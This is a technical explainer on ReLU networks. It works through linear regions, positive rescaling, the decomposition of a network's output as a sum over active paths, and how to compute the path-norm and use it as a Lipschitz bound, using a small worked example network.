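# ReLU networks as sums over active paths, and the path-norm

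## What is a ReLU network, and what stays fixed inside a linear region?

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose units apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Alston Householder used this function in 1941 in a model of nerve fibres, but it became common in machine learning only around 2010. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) write that it has become the most commonly used type of activation function (the function a unit applies to its total input). However, many transformers, the networks behind current language models, use smoother relatives of it.

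On any one input, each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and the rest of the computation is multiplication and addition. We can therefore write the output as a sum over paths from input to output, with one product of weights for each path. The path-norm measures the size of the whole network by the size of these products. Researchers have used this "path view" to prove bounds on how well networks perform on new data, to design training and pruning methods, and to explain individual outputs.

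### Units, layers and gates

A network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through layers of units to produce one or more numbers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU to the total. The total before the ReLU is the unit's pre-activation, written z. The output unit usually takes a weighted sum and applies no ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and biases. After training, they stay fixed and only the input varies.

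The ReLU has a second form, on which the whole path view depends:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z) = z · (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0)

The factor of 1 or 0 is the unit's gate. If z = 3, the gate is 1 and the unit returns 3; if z = −2, the gate is 0 and the unit returns 0. This splits the function exactly into a factor that is linear in z and a gate that depends on z's sign.

The activation pattern of a network on a given input is the list of all its gates. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, which did much to popularise the ReLU, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) explained that the input determines which units are active, that the computation is linear on those units, and that the only non-linearity comes from "path selection". They also noted that after a uniform random initialisation, about half of the hidden units (those between input and output) return exactly zero.

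### An example with four units

The following network has two inputs, two layers of two ReLU units each, one output and no biases.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2)
g1 = ReLU(h1 − h2)
g2 = ReLU(h1 + h2)
y  = 2·g1 − g2
```

For the input (1, −1), the pre-activation of h1 is 1 + 1 = 2 and that of h2 is 2 − 1 = 1, so both units are on. The pre-activations of g1 and g2 are 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3, so these units are on too. The output is 2·1 − 3 = −1.

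If the four gates stay at 1 while the input varies, each ReLU returns its pre-activation unchanged. Then h1 = x1 − x2, h2 = 2·x1 + x2, g1 = h1 − h2 = −x1 − 2·x2, and g2 = h1 + h2 = 3·x1. The output is 2·g1 − g2 = 2·(−x1 − 2·x2) − 3·x1 = −5·x1 − 4·x2. With its gates fixed, the network is a single linear formula whose slope, (−5, −4), lists how fast the output changes with each input.

The same thing happens in any ReLU network. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write it with matrices. For a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices A1, A2, A3 and bias vectors b1, b2, b3, put the gates of each hidden layer on the diagonal of a matrix, D1 or D2, with zeros elsewhere. The output for that activation pattern is

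A3·D2·(A2·D1·(A1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

Every step is a matrix product or the addition of a constant, so the result is an affine function of x (a linear function plus a constant). In the example, A3 is (2, −1), and the product A3·D2·A2·D1·A1 with all gates on is again (−5, −4). *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) points out that the argument also covers convolutional layers and skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it and add it back in later), because these are linear maps too.

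A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Within a region, the network's slope and constant stay the same. The example network has five linear regions.

| Gates (h1, h2, g1, g2) | Where | Output y | Slope | Sample input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | x1 ≤ x2 and 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) gives 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | x1 ≤ x2 and 2·x1 + x2 > 0 | −2·x1 − x2 | (−2, −1) | (0, 1) gives −1 |
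| (1, 0, 1, 1) | x1 > x2 and 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) gives 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | x1 > x2, 2·x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 0 | −3·x1 | (−3, 0) | (1, 0) gives −3 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | x1 > x2, 2·x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 + 2·x2 < 0 | −5·x1 − 4·x2 | (−5, −4) | (1, −1) gives −1 |

Four gates could be on or off in sixteen combinations, but eleven of them never occur because the second layer depends on the first. If h1 and h2 are both off, g1 and g2 get zero and must be off. If only h2 is on, g1's pre-activation is negative, so g1 is off. g2 adds two numbers that are never negative, so it is on whenever either is positive.

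Each of the five regions is a wedge with its tip at the origin. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) state the general result in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that without biases the regions are cones and the maps on them are linear, with no constant term. The input (100, −100) therefore has the same gates as (1, −1) and an output a hundred times as large. A bias would move a border away from the origin. If h1 were ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1), it would switch on only where x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1, and constants would appear in some of the formulas.

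### At the borders

The output is continuous across region boundaries, even where the slope jumps. As the input moves from (1, 0) to (1, −1), the output at first stays at −3, because the formula is −3·x1 and x1 is constant. At (1, −0.5) the input crosses the line x1 + 2·x2 = 0, g1 switches on, and the formula becomes −5·x1 − 4·x2. At the crossing, the new formula also gives −5 + 2 = −3. The output then rises to −1 at (1, −1).

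This would hold for other numbers too. A gate can flip only where its pre-activation passes through zero, and multiplying zero by 1 or by 0 gives the same result. The unit's output, and everything computed from it, therefore doesn't jump at the border, but the slope can change. Beyond the border, g1 grows as −x1 − 2·x2 and its weight into the output is 2, so the output's slope changes by 2·(−1, −2) = (−2, −4), from (−3, 0) to (−5, −4). On the border the slope has no single value, and the usual convention gives a unit with z = 0 a gate of 0.

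With two inputs, the borders of first-layer units are straight lines (planes or hyperplanes with more inputs), because their pre-activations are affine in the input everywhere. Units in later layers can have bent borders. In the example, g1 is on in two adjacent wedges, and its border bends at the origin, where the ray through (−1, −1) meets the ray through (2, −1). Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that, for all but exceptional choices of weights, a border can bend only where it meets the border of a unit in an earlier layer. They also show that every region of constant activation pattern is convex, so if two inputs share a pattern, every input on the line segment between them shares it too.

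### How many regions there are

The definition of a linear region by activation pattern is one of several in the literature, and Stargalla and colleagues collect six. Some count activation patterns, while others ignore the gates and count the pieces on which the function itself is affine. These counts can differ because two patterns can give the same affine function, for instance when a whole layer is off and the gates before it no longer matter. Stargalla and colleagues give a small example with six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) for inputs x and y. It has seven activation patterns, two of which occur only along a ray, but the function has only three affine pieces. In the example network above, all six definitions give five regions, because every region has its own slope and none is just a line or point.

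*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that the maximal number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. For networks with random weights and biases, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of activation regions per unit volume of input space is at most about (T·N)^n / n!, where N is the number of units, n the number of inputs and T a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula, but T depends on how steep the units' responses are, and nothing guarantees in advance that these stay moderate during training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore also counted regions in networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On planes through the origin and two training images, they found roughly N²/2 regions at the start, and this number changed little over training. For 60 units that is about 1,800 regions, compared with 2^60 conceivable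 activation patterns.

Even so, nobody should expect to list the regions of a large network, and a theory that needed the full list would be useless in practice. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. A fast method for it would therefore give fast methods for a wide class of counting problems that most computer scientists believe have none. In a one-hidden-layer network, it is easy to decide whether there is more than one activation pattern or whether the function is affine, but deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers.

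### Rescaling

The ReLU has one more property that the path view needs. For any positive λ,

ReLU(λ·z) = λ·ReLU(z)

ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that ReLU(λ·z) = λ·ReLU(z) for any λ > 0. This holds because λ·z has the same sign as z, so the gate does not change and λ factors out. It fails when λ is negative. For example, ReLU(−1·2) is 0, while −1·ReLU(2) is −2.

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. This is called a rescaling. If the unit has a bias, the bias must be multiplied by the same number as the incoming weights, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) specifies.

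Try it on h1 with a factor of 10. The unit becomes ReLU(10·x1 − 10·x2), and its weights into g1 and g2 drop from 1 to 0.1:

```
h1 = ReLU(10·x1 − 10·x2)
h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2)
g1 = ReLU(0.1·h1 − h2)
g2 = ReLU(0.1·h1 + h2)
y  = 2·g1 − g2
```

At (1, −1), h1 is now 20 instead of 2. But g1 is still 0.1·20 − 1 = 1, g2 is still 0.1·20 + 1 = 3, and the output is still −1. At (0, −1), h1 is 10, h2 is off, g1 and g2 are both 1, and the output is 1, which matches the table. The output is unchanged at every other input too, because 0.1·ReLU(10·(x1 − x2)) always equals ReLU(x1 − x2). The gates, the five regions and their slopes also stay the same.

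However, the sum of the squared weights, a common measure of a network's size, has risen from 16 to 212.02. A factor of 1,000 would raise it above two million. Any measure of size that treats the weights one at a time can be inflated in this way without changing what the network computes.

Glorot and colleagues mentioned the freedom to rescale as a drawback because it can cause ill-conditioning (badly matched scales among the parameters). Later work studies it as a symmetry in its own right. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Other homogeneous functions have the same freedom, including the leaky ReLU, which lets a small multiple of negative inputs through. A purely linear network has far more, since any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between two layers without changing the network's function.

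*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) gives the example of a single unit with incoming weight v, bias w and outgoing weight u. Its output is u·ReLU(v·x + w), which equals the gate times (u·v·x + u·w). Rescaling the unit, by multiplying v and w by a positive λ and dividing u by λ, changes all three parameters but not the products u·v and u·w. The path view is built from products of this kind, taken along whole paths through a network.

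### Two questions about the slope

Inside a region, the slope describes how the network's output responds to its input. Substituting one formula into the next, as above, gives the right slope but doesn't show where its entries come from. In the region with slope (−3, 0), for example, the output does not respond to x2, even though x2 feeds into h1 and h2, both are on, and both feed into g2, which is also on. The influences of x2 cancel, but the second entry of the slope would also be 0 if x2 had no connection to the output. The sum over active paths shows each contribution separately.

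The other question is how large the slopes can get. In the example's table, the steepest region has slope (−5, −4), so if neither input moves by more than 1, the output moves by at most 5 + 4 = 9. This 9 is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For a large network there is no such table, so a bound has to come directly from the weights. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) studies a related problem, how far the output moves when the weights change, and gives two requirements for a good bound. It should be the same for all rescaled versions of a network, because the quantity being bounded is, and it should be easy to compute. Both requirements apply equally when the input changes instead. The sum of squared weights fails the first requirement, which the path-norm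 was designed to meet.

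## Why does the output equal a sum over active paths?

Once the gates are known, a ReLU network only multiplies and adds, so we can expand its output as we would any product of sums. Expanding (a + b)·(c + d) gives four terms, one for each way of taking a letter from each bracket. Expanding the network's output gives one term for each path from an input to the output, where a path takes one connection from each layer. Each term is the input's value times the weights and gates along its path.

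### Multiplying out the layers

Take the matrix formula for two hidden layers from the previous section and leave out the biases. With the weight matrices renamed W1, W2 and W3, because the letter A has another use from here on, it reads

y = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1·x

The same computation, unit by unit, looks like this:

```
h[j] = d[j] · (sum over i of W1[j,i]·x[i])
g[k] = e[k] · (sum over j of W2[k,j]·h[j])
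y    = sum over k of W3[k]·g[k]
```

Here d[j] and e[k] are the gates of the first and second hidden layer, and W1[j,i] is the weight from input i to unit j. Now substitute the first line into the second and the second into the third. All the sums move to the front and leave a single product behind them:

```
y = sum over i, j, k of  x[i] · (W1[j,i]·W2[k,j]·W3[k]) · (d[j]·e[k])
```

Each choice of i, j and k is one path, from input i through unit j and unit k to the output. The middle bracket is the path weight, the product of the weights along the path. The last bracket is a product of zeros and ones, so it equals 1 if both gates are on and 0 if either is off. In words,

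output = sum over all paths of (input value) × (path weight) × (1 if every gate on the path is on, otherwise 0)

A path with even one gate off adds zero, so the output is the sum over the active paths alone. This is exact for every input, because each input has some activation pattern. Deeper networks have more sums and longer products, but the steps are the same.

### The eight paths of the example

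The example network has two input units, two hidden layers of two units each and one output unit, so it has 2·2·2·1 = 8 paths. The table lists the paths with their weights and the term each one adds to the output for two input vectors.

| Path | Path weight | Term at (1, −1) | Term at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → g1 → y | 1·1·2 = 2 | 2 | 0 (off) |
| x1 → h2 → g1 → y | 2·(−1)·2 = −4 | −4 | 0 (off) |
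| x1 → h1 → g2 → y | 1·1·(−1) = −1 | −1 | 0 (off) |
| x1 → h2 → g2 → y | 2·1·(−1) = −2 | −2 | −2 |
| x2 → h1 → g1 → y | (−1)·1·2 = −2 | 2 | 0 (off) |
| x2 → h2 → g1 → y | 1·(−1)·2 = −2 | 2 | 0 (off) |
| x2 → h1 → g2 → y | (−1)·1·(−1) = 1 | −1 | 0 (off) |
| x2 → h2 → g2 → y | 1·1·(−1) = −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum | | −1 | −4 |

At (1, −1) all four units are on, so all eight paths are active. The weights of the paths from x1 add up to −5 and those from x2 to −4, matching the slope (−5, −4) found earlier by substitution. The output is 1·(−5) + (−1)·(−4) = −1.

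At the input (1, 2), the pre-activation of h1 is 1 − 2 = −1, so h1 is off, and h2 outputs 4. The pre-activation of g1 is 0 − 4 = −4, so g1 is also off, and g2 outputs 4. The only active route through the hidden layers is h2 → g2, so each input has one active path, with weights −2 and −1 respectively. Summing over these paths gives 1·(−2) + 2·(−1) = −4, and running the network directly gives the same output, 2·0 − 4 = −4.

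The path sum also shows why x2 has no effect on the output in the region with slope (−3, 0). At (1, 0), which lies in this region, g1 is off and the four paths through g2 are active. Two of them start at x2, and their weights cancel because the path through h1 has weight 1 and the path through h2 has weight −1. An input with no connections would also have slope 0, but both of these weights would be 0.

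### The slope is the same sum without the input values

Inside a linear region the gates and the path weights stay fixed, so only the input values in the sum change. The derivative of the output with respect to input i is therefore the sum of the weights of the active paths that start at i.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, describe the path weights as elementary bricks that add up to the slopes in the different regions. In the example, eight bricks make all five slopes:

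- With no active path, the slope is (0, 0).
- The two paths through h2 and g2 give (−2, −1).
- The four paths through h1 give (1, −1).
- The four paths through g2 give (−3, 0).
- All eight give (−5, −4).

On a border, where a gate's pre-activation is zero, Gonon and colleagues follow the usual convention and count the gate as off, while Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, count it as on. The path sum is the same either way, because the paths through that gate add up to zero. At (1, −0.5), for example, the four paths through g1 add up to 1·(2 − 4) + (−0.5)·(−2 − 2) = 0.

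### One factor for the weights, one for the gates

The path sum separates into a factor that depends only on the weights and a factor that holds the gates. Write θ for all the weights and biases of the network. For a network with one output, Gonon and colleagues write the sum as

output = ⟨Φ(θ), A(θ, x)·(x, 1)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The vector (x, 1) is the input x with a 1 appended for the biases.

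The path-lifting Φ(θ) is a vector that lists the weight of each path. In the example, it is (2, −4, −1, −2, −2, −2, 1, −1) for every input, with entries in the same order as the table.

The path-activation matrix A(θ, x) has one row per path, one column per input and one column for biases. The row of an active path has a single 1, in the column of the input where the path starts, and the row of an inactive path is all zeros. In the example the matrix has eight rows and three columns. At (1, 2) only the fourth and eighth rows contain a 1, and multiplying the matrix by (1, 2, 1) gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2). This vector, which some authors call the neural path feature, lists the input value on every active path. Its inner product with Φ is 1·(−2) + 2·(−1) = −4.

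Rescaling a unit changes neither the weight of a path nor whether the path is active. Every path through the unit uses exactly one incoming weight, which is multiplied by a positive number, and one outgoing weight, which is divided by the same number, so the path weight stays the same. No gate flips because the number is positive. For example, after rescaling h1 by 10, the weight of the first path is 10·0.1·2, which is still 2.

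### Biases, skip connections and max-pooling

Earlier definitions of the path-lifting covered only simple architectures, mostly fully connected layers. Gonon and colleagues extended the definition to any network whose connections form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that signals never run in a loop. They prove that each unit's value is a sum over the paths that end there, taking the units one at a time so that each comes after the units that feed it.

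The only path that ends at an input is the input itself. The value of a later ReLU unit v is its gate times the sum of its bias and the weighted values of the units that feed it. By the previous steps, each of those values is a sum over paths, so we can substitute these sums. Every path that ends at v is either v alone or a path to one of the units that feed it, extended by one connection, so the substitution produces exactly one term for each path to v.

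The path consisting of v alone accounts for v's bias. Continued to the output, it becomes a bias path. Its weight is the bias times the weights that follow, its input value is always 1, and it is active if v and all later units on it are on. If h1 in the example were ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1), the bias of −1 would add two paths, one through g1 with weight −1·1·2 = −2 and one through g2 with weight −1·1·(−1) = 1. At (2, −2) all units are on. The eight original paths sum to 2·(−5) + (−2)·(−4) = −2 and the bias paths sum to −1, so the output is −3. Running the network gives the same result, with h1 = 3, h2 = 2, g1 = 1, g2 = 5 and 2·1 − 5 = −3. We could also treat the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which is why the formula contains (x, 1).

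A skip connection is an extra edge in the graph, so it creates paths of a different length. Connecting h1 directly to the output with weight 1 adds two paths, x1 → h1 → y with weight 1 and x2 → h1 → y with weight −1. Whether they are active depends only on the gate of h1. At the input (1, −1), they add 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2 to the output, which is the value of h1.

A max-pooling unit returns the largest of its inputs, so it is never on or off as a whole. Gonon and colleagues instead put a gate on each incoming connection. If the unit receives 3, 7 and 5, only the paths that arrive with the 7 continue. In a tie, only the first of the tied units in a fixed order counts, because otherwise the sum would include the maximum more than once. An average-pooling unit weights each input by one over the number of inputs and adds them up, and its gate is always on.

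Convolutional layers are ordinary layers with repeated weights, and batch normalisation is a fixed affine map after training. The formula therefore covers standard image classifiers such as ResNets. It doesn't cover attention, the mechanism that transformers use to move information between words.

### The gates depend on the weights too

When A is fixed, the output is linear in Φ, so doubling the change in the path weights doubles the change in the output. But the weights also determine which units are on, so changing them can change A.

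In the example at (1, 0), the output is −3 and g1 is off. If we raise the weight from x1 to h1 from 1 to w, the only active path that uses this weight goes through g2 and has weight −w, so the output becomes −w − 2. At w = 1.5, for instance, it is −3.5. This formula holds only until w = 2, because above that g1 switches on and the path through h1 and g1, with weight 2w, also counts. At w = 3 we get h1 = 3, h2 = 2, g1 = 1 and g2 = 5, so the output is −3, while the formula with the gates held fixed gives −5.

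Linearity does hold locally. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list of inputs, the activation factor A takes only finitely many values as the weights vary. The borders between the sets of weights on which A is constant have measure zero, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely miss them. Almost every θ therefore has a neighbourhood in which the change in the output equals A times the change in Φ. The theorem gives no size for this neighbourhood, which may be small when there are many inputs, because more gates could flip.

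Working with the path-lifting still has an advantage over working with the weights themselves. According to a table in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, the function is locally polynomial in the weights but locally linear in the path-lifting.

### What the path weights determine about the function

If two networks with the same architecture have equal path-lifting, do they compute the same function? Not always. The networks ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) both have a single path with weight 1, since 1·1 = (−1)·(−1). At x = 2 the first returns 2 and the second returns 0. What differs is the signs of the individual weights. For a single unit with incoming weight v, bias w and outgoing weight u, Lebeurrier and colleagues give the formula

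u·ReLU(v·x + w) = sign(u)·ReLU(sign(u)·(u·v·x + u·w))

The right-hand side contains only the path weights u·v and u·w and the sign of u.

Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, prove the corresponding result for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. If every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight and at least one nonzero outgoing weight, then the path-lifting and the signs of the weights together determine all the weights and biases up to rescaling, and therefore determine the function.

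Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that, without the signs, the path-lifting still determines the parameters up to a looser kind of rescaling, in which the factors may be negative, once units that can't affect the output are set aside. A negative factor leaves every path weight unchanged but can change the function. If we multiply the weights into and out of h1 in the example by −1, all eight path weights stay the same, but the output at (1, 2) changes from −4 to −3. Each of the four hidden units allows one such flip, so the path weights of the example are compatible with at most 2^4 = 16 functions.

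In the other direction, one function can have several path-liftings. Stock and Gribonval give the example

x = ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(−(x − t)) + t

which holds for every number t. The bias paths have weights −t, −t and t, so each t gives a different path-lifting for the same function. The cause is a pair of "twins", their word for two units in a layer whose incoming weights and biases are proportional. Here one unit's are −1 times the other's.

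A second example has no twins:

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−(x − 1)) − 1

Both sides equal −x below 0, 0 between 0 and 1, and x − 1 above 1. On each side, the two paths from x have weights −1 and 1, which sum to zero. Stock and Gribonval call a network with one hidden layer irreducible if no group of hidden units cancels in this way for every pair of input and output. They prove that the function's values on some bounded set of inputs determine a network of this depth, up to rescaling and reordering of units, exactly when it is irreducible and has no twins. They don't have a complete answer for deeper networks. They give an example with two hidden layers and no twins whose weights can change slightly, by more than a rescaling, without changing the function.

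All this assumes that we know the function on a whole region of inputs. Someone trying to copy a model through its public interface has only a finite list of inputs and answers. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues ask when such a list determines the weights locally, meaning that no other weights nearby give the same answers except by rescaling. They derive a test from the path-lifting that needs no list of paths:

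1. For each hidden unit, hold its largest outgoing weight fixed, which removes the freedom to rescale.
2. Compute the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to the remaining parameters, using ordinary backpropagation.
3. Check whether the rank of the resulting matrix equals the number of remaining parameters. If it does, the list determines the weights locally.

The test can succeed only if there are at least as many output numbers as remaining parameters. If we give the example a bias at every unit, it has 15 parameters. Removing one for each of the four hidden units leaves 11, so the list needs at least 11 inputs. Failing the test doesn't prove that the weights are undetermined. A second condition can prove that, but checking it requires the rank of a matrix with one column per path, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues left open how to compute that rank efficiently.

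### How many paths there are

In a fully connected network, the number of paths from input to output is the product of the layer widths, counting the input and output layers. Each extra layer multiplies the number of paths, while it only adds to the number of weights. Lebeurrier and colleagues counted both for several image classifiers, with small colour images of 32 by 32 pixels as input:

| Network | Parameters | Paths |
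|---|---|---|
| Example network | 10 | 8 |
| Three hidden layers of 500 units | 2,042,510 | 3.84 × 10^12 |
| ResNet-18 | 11,689,512 | 2.24 × 10^53 |
| VGG-16 | 138,357,544 | 5.89 × 10^54 |
| ResNet-34 | 21,797,672 | 1.19 × 10^100 |
| ResNet-50 | 25,557,032 | 2.64 × 10^136 |

VGG-16 has more than six times as many parameters as ResNet-34, but ResNet-34 has about twice as many layers and roughly 10^45 times as many paths.

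The entries of such a long vector can't vary independently. In the example, the paths x1 → h1 → g1 → y and x2 → h1 → g1 → y have weights 2 and −2, and the corresponding paths through h1 and g2 have weights −1 and 1. The ratio is −1 in both cases. Both ratios equal the ratio of the two weights into h1, so no choice of weights could change one without changing the other.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that the possible values of Φ, apart from degenerate cases, form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the network with three hidden layers of 500 units, the surface has 2,042,510 − 1,500 = 2,041,010 dimensions, in a space with 3.84 trillion. A theorem or method that treats the path weights as free variables therefore allows many vectors that no network can produce.

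No computer could store a vector with 10^53 entries, and Lebeurrier and colleagues counted the paths without listing them. They set every parameter to 1, which made each path weight 1, and ran the network once on an input of ones. In the example, h1 and h2 each equal 1 + 1 = 2, g1 and g2 each equal 2 + 2 = 4, and the output is 4 + 4 = 8, the number of paths.

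## What is the path-norm, and how is it computed without listing the paths?

A path-norm of a network is a norm of its path-lifting Φ(θ), so rescaling leaves it unchanged. The path-lifting of a large network is too long to write out, but a single forward pass can compute its norm, using much the same method as for counting the paths.

### Definitions

For any positive number q,

Lq path-norm = (sum over all paths of |path weight|^q)^(1/q)

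The path weights of the example network are 2, −4, −1, −2, −2, −2, 1 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 15, which is the L1 path-norm. Their squares add up to 35, so the L2 path-norm is √35, or about 5.92. As q grows, the Lq path-norm approaches 4, the largest absolute path weight. The L4 path-norm is already about 4.24. Bias paths count like any others. Giving h1 a bias of −1 adds paths with weights −2 and 1, which raises the L1 path-norm to 18.

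For networks with several outputs, Gonon and colleagues define a mixed path-norm with two settings, q and r. It takes the Lq norm of the weights of the paths that end at each output, then the Lr norm of the results. Suppose the example had a second output, g1 + g2. The absolute weights of the paths to it add up to 10, so with q = 1 the two outputs have the values 15 and 10. The mixed norm is then 25 for r = 1, √325 (about 18.03) for r = 2, and 15, the larger of the two values, for r = ∞.

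Some papers, such as *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015), measure a function by the smallest path-norm over all weights with which a given architecture computes it. This minimum can be far below the path-norm of a particular network. For example, Stock and Gribonval's network ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(−(x − t)) + t computes the function x whatever the value of t, but its L1 path-norm is 2 + 3·|t|, which is 2 at t = 0 and 302 at t = 100. The minimum for networks with one hidden layer is 2, because the units that are on for large positive x must produce a slope of 1, and so must the different units that are on for large negative x. Finding the minimum in general requires searching over all weights, so "path-norm" below means the value for the given weights.

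### One run with ones

The recipe for the Lq path-norm has three steps:

1. Replace every weight and bias by its absolute value, raised to the power q.
2. Run the network on an input of ones.
3. Take the q-th root of the output.

For q = 1 the example gives:

```
h1 = 1·1 + 1·1 = 2
h2 = 2·1 + 1·1 = 3
g1 = 1·2 + 1·3 = 5
g2 = 1·2 + 1·3 = 5
y  = 2·5 + 1·5 = 15
```

For q = 2, we square each weight. The first layer then gives (2, 5), the second gives (7, 7), and the output is 4·7 + 1·7 = 35. The L2 path-norm is √35.

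The proof uses the path sum. With the new weights, no unit receives a negative number. If a unit receives a positive total, its gate is on. If it receives exactly zero, its gate is off, but every path that reaches it has weight zero, so leaving these paths out doesn't change the sum. The output is therefore the sum over all paths of input value times path weight. Every input value is 1, and each new path weight is a product of terms |w|^q, which equals the absolute value of the old path weight raised to the power q. The output is thus the sum in the definition, and taking its q-th root gives the path-norm.

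The run is fast because it shares work between paths. Adding up the eight products in the example is the same as evaluating

2·(1·(1 + 1) + 1·(2 + 1)) + 1·(1·(1 + 1) + 1·(2 + 1)) = 15

and the run computes each bracket only once, however many paths go through it. The value at each unit along the way is the path-norm of the part of the network that ends there. For example, the paths that end at h2 have an L1 path-norm of 3.

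The numbers can become too large for 32-bit arithmetic, whose limit is about 3.4 × 10^38. The L1 run overflowed for ResNet-34 and the three deeper ResNets that Gonon and colleagues tried.

### Max-pooling

The recipe fails if the network has a max-pooling unit. For example, a unit that returns the larger of x1 and x2 has two paths of weight 1, so its L1 path-norm is 2. But on an input of ones it returns max(1, 1) = 1, because only one of the two paths is active.

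Gonon and colleagues fix the recipe by making each max-pooling unit add up its inputs during the run, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. This works because the path-lifting depends only on the connections and their weights, which the change doesn't affect. Average-pooling also needs care. A unit that averages four inputs has four weights of 1/4, and for the L2 path-norm these must be squared to 1/16 like any other weight. Software that treats averaging as a fixed operation would leave them at 1/4.

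### A bound on how fast the output can change

The L1 path-norm is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For any two inputs x and x′ of a network with one output,

|output at x − output at x′| ≤ L1 path-norm × δ

where δ is the largest change in any single input. If x1 moves by 0.5 and x2 by 0.2, for instance, δ is 0.5.

Suppose first that x and x′ lie in the same linear region. They have the same active paths, so their outputs differ by the sum, over those paths, of each path's weight times the change in the input where it starts. No input changes by more than δ, so the output changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights of the active paths. Including the inactive paths cannot decrease this sum, and the total is the L1 path-norm. Bias paths cancel because their input is always 1, so the bound would hold without them.

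The bound also holds when x and x′ lie in different regions. The straight line between them passes through finitely many regions, and the bound holds on each stretch. A stretch that covers a quarter of the line changes every input by a quarter of its total change, so the stretches' δ values add up to the δ for the whole line. The output doesn't jump at the borders, so its changes on the stretches add up to its total change.

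Neyshabur already noted in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) that the L1 path-norm controls this Lipschitz constant in layered networks. Gonon and colleagues proved the bound for networks with skip connections, pooling and several outputs. With several outputs, the mixed norm with q = 1 replaces the L1 path-norm, and r determines how to measure the change in the outputs. If the example had g1 + g2 as a second output, choosing r = ∞ would show that neither output can change by more than 15·δ.

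### Why the bound is 15 when the true value is 9

The path-norm of the example exceeds its Lipschitz constant for two reasons. Paths of opposite sign partly cancel in the slope, but the norm adds their absolute values. The norm also counts paths that are inactive in the region. The table splits the 15 into these parts. The size of the slope is the sum of its absolute entries.

| Gates (h1, h2, g1, g2) | Slope | Size of slope | Cancelled by opposite signs | Weight of inactive paths |
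|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | (−2, −1) | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | (−3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (−5, −4) | 9 | 6 | 0 |

In the third row, for example, the active paths have weights 2, −1, −2 and 1. Their absolute values add up to 6, but the slope has size 2, so cancellation removes 4. The other four paths are off and have a total absolute weight of 9.

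All eight paths are active in the steepest region, so the gap between 9 and 15 arises only because path weights with opposite signs cancel. The weights of the four paths from x1 sum to −5, while their absolute values sum to 9. For the four paths from x2, these sums are −4 and 6.

In other networks the gap comes from the gates alone. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Its two paths each have weight 1, so nothing cancels and the path-norm is 2, but the paths are never active at the same input. Max-pooling has the same effect. If x1 and x2 each change by at most δ, the larger of them also changes by at most δ, but the path-norm is 2.

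The bound holds for every set of weights that computes a given function, so the function's smallest path-norm is at least its Lipschitz constant. For the example network's function, the smallest path-norm on this architecture is between 9 and 15.

### The product of layer norms

Another common bound on the Lipschitz constant is the product of the layers' norms. To get a layer's norm, we add up the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights and take the largest of these sums. The product is a bound because a layer can't magnify the largest change in its inputs by more than its norm, and the ReLU never magnifies a change.

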